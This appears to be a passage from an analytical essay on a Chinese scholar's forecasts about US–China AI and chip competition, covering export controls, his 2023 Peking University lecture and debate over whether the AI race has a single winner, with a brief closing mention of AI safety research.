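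They also described how interdependence might restrain Washington. In their account, export bans hurt American suppliers, the suppliers lobby, and the government then issues licences or exemptions. The chip sales are the relevant evidence, since total trade includes soybeans and furniture and can grow while technology ties weaken. Even the chip figures need some caution, because in 2021 a worldwide shortage gave Chinese customers good reason to stockpile. They also wrote that Washington kept extending a temporary licence for dealings with Huawei, but that licence had already lapsed in August 2020.

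The US has since both tightened and loosened its restrictions. In 2024 the Biden administration revoked licences under which Intel and Qualcomm were still selling chips to Huawei. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, export its H200 processor to China in return for a 25% fee (Babic and Wong 2026). Suppliers can evidently win exemptions by lobbying, but they cannot count on keeping them.

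Chen and Wang expected American policy to develop in three directions. They thought sanctions would become broader and more precise, covering more companies while sparing trade that mattered to American business. Five months later, in October 2022, Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China as a whole. The rules set precise performance thresholds for chips, but they went well beyond the lists of named companies that Chen and Wang had described.

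They also expected Washington to recruit allies to limit China's access to high-end technology, which was their best forecast. Japan and the Netherlands, which make much of the world's chipmaking equipment, introduced their own restrictions in 2023. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere could breach American export rules. UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, called this a global ban and described it, together with new chip deals in the Middle East, as part of a move towards "bloc formation".

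Their last expectation was that Washington would try to bring China into a new order governed by American rules. This is hard to reconcile with their previous expectation, since shutting a country out gives it less reason to follow the rules. Selling H200 chips to China partly fits the last expectation, because Chinese developers who use American chips remain dependent on American suppliers. Other proposals would move towards exclusion, such as a total ban on Chinese large models, which the second Trump administration has reportedly considered, according to Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026).

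Chen and Wang wrote mainly about what the United States would do, but Beijing has since also cut ties. In the spring of 2026, China's planning agency blocked Meta's proposed purchase of Manus, an AI company that originated in China. Zhang (2026) describes DeepSeek's release of its V4 model a few days earlier as part of a push for self-sufficiency, from software to chips.

### The Peking University lecture

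Chen gave a broader account of AI on 18 May 2023 in a lecture at Peking University, "Technological Revolution and International Relations". He said tools such as ChatGPT marked "the second leap in human productivity", though the surviving record is a summary by the host institute, so the wording may not be his. The summary contains at least one mistake, expanding AIGC as "Artificial Intelligence in Games and Computation" rather than AI-generated content, which is the usual meaning in China and clearly what Chen was discussing.

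Chen described four effects on international relations:

- Countries that complete a technological revolution early gain economic and military strength. This changes the balance of power and may lead them to adopt different foreign policies.
- AI may widen the gap between developed and developing countries.
- It may intensify the technology competition between China and the United States.
- It may change how states fight wars, conduct propaganda and govern technology.

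The first of these comes from the realist tradition, which explains states' behaviour largely by their relative power. He and Heeks note that such realists tend to see great-power competition as the inevitable result of a shifting balance of power, and they cite Graham Allison, whose book Chen translated. As summarised, Chen made the weaker claim that a change in power "can" alter a country's strategy, and he did not say that war becomes likely.

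The claim about poorer countries is more open to doubt. Training a leading model takes money and chips that most of them lack. But Chinese developers have released many strong models that anyone can download, so a country can use AI it could not have built, though it would still need computing power to run the models.

He also predicted, correctly so far, that American bans on chip exports and restrictions on investment would limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. American companies control roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies around 10%, according to a January 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs by Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official. Export controls explain only part of the difference, since American companies have also spent far more on data centres.

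### A race without a single winner?

Chen's latest known statement on AI is *The AI Superpower Rivalry*, a 2025 article in The Diplomat written with Yingfan Chen and Runyu Huang. Its subtitle raises the question of whether the contest is zero-sum. According to its summary line, a simple "who's winning" frame overlooks the complexity of the rivalry, and "multiple specialized and adaptable systems" will define the future of AI, "not a single dominant architecture".

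If AI develops into many specialised systems, China could lead in factory robots while the United States leads in drug discovery, and there would be no single winner. But one country could also lead in most of the specialities. Both countries can grow richer from AI while still competing for military advantage, which one can gain only at the other's expense.

Brandon Kirk Williams makes the opposing case in the *Washington Quarterly*. Williams (2025) agrees with Chen and his co-authors that AI will spread into everything, and expects it to become as ordinary as electricity or the internet. But he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that leadership matters all the more. He thinks the competition will either upset the balance of power or sustain American leadership, and that "global dominance" of the main instruments of national competitiveness is at stake. To answer him, Chen and his co-authors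 would need to show that being behind in AI does a country little lasting harm, since variety among systems is not enough.

Jinghan Zeng questions a different part of the "AI cold war" story, the idea that China is carrying out a single plan to win. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2020), Zeng argues that domestic players competing for resources are the main force behind the country's AI plans, and that their motives are economic. This supports Chen's suspicion of simple frames and fits the mixed list of proposals at the 2019 Two Sessions. It fits less well with an article that presented those meetings as a statement of ambition. Zeng wrote before the chip controls, which have since given Beijing a strong geopolitical reason to coordinate.

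In May 2025, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated that Chinese AI models were probably about three to six months behind American ones. It based this on public Elo benchmarks, which rank models by how often they win head-to-head comparisons. It also thought that new algorithms or AI agents could shift the balance considerably before 2030.

That estimate supports Chen's objection to "who's winning" more than it supports his prediction about architecture. The United States had a large lead in computing power but only a narrow one in models. MERICS's *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* found Chinese AI companies turning towards specialised applications, as Chen and his co-authors would expect. But companies commonly build such applications on general-purpose models, and the strongest systems are still general ones. A gap of three to six months also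 suggests that a large disadvantage in computing power, which Chen had stressed in 2023, need not make models equally inferior in quality. According to MERICS, the hardware shortage still hinders wider deployment.

### Risks from AI itself

Much of the wider debate about AI concerns dangers that do not depend on which country leads. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and others study how people might lose control of very capable systems or how AI could cause a catastrophe. Chen's articles on Huawei and on standards, his article with Wang and the summary of his lecture mention none of these subjects. They treat technology as a source of wealth and state power. He comes closest in the question session at Peking University, where he and the audience discussed the future "value orientation" of AI, along with network and data security, but the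 summary does not give his views.

A few English texts are not enough to establish his opinion, and the 2020 book may well discuss such risks. Other Chinese scholars of international relations have written about them directly. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 dialogues on AI and security since 2019. After Xi and Trump agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, the centre published *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). In the opening essay of the Chinese edition, *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), Xiao Qian calls AI safety a subject for cooperation that the two countries should not neglect.
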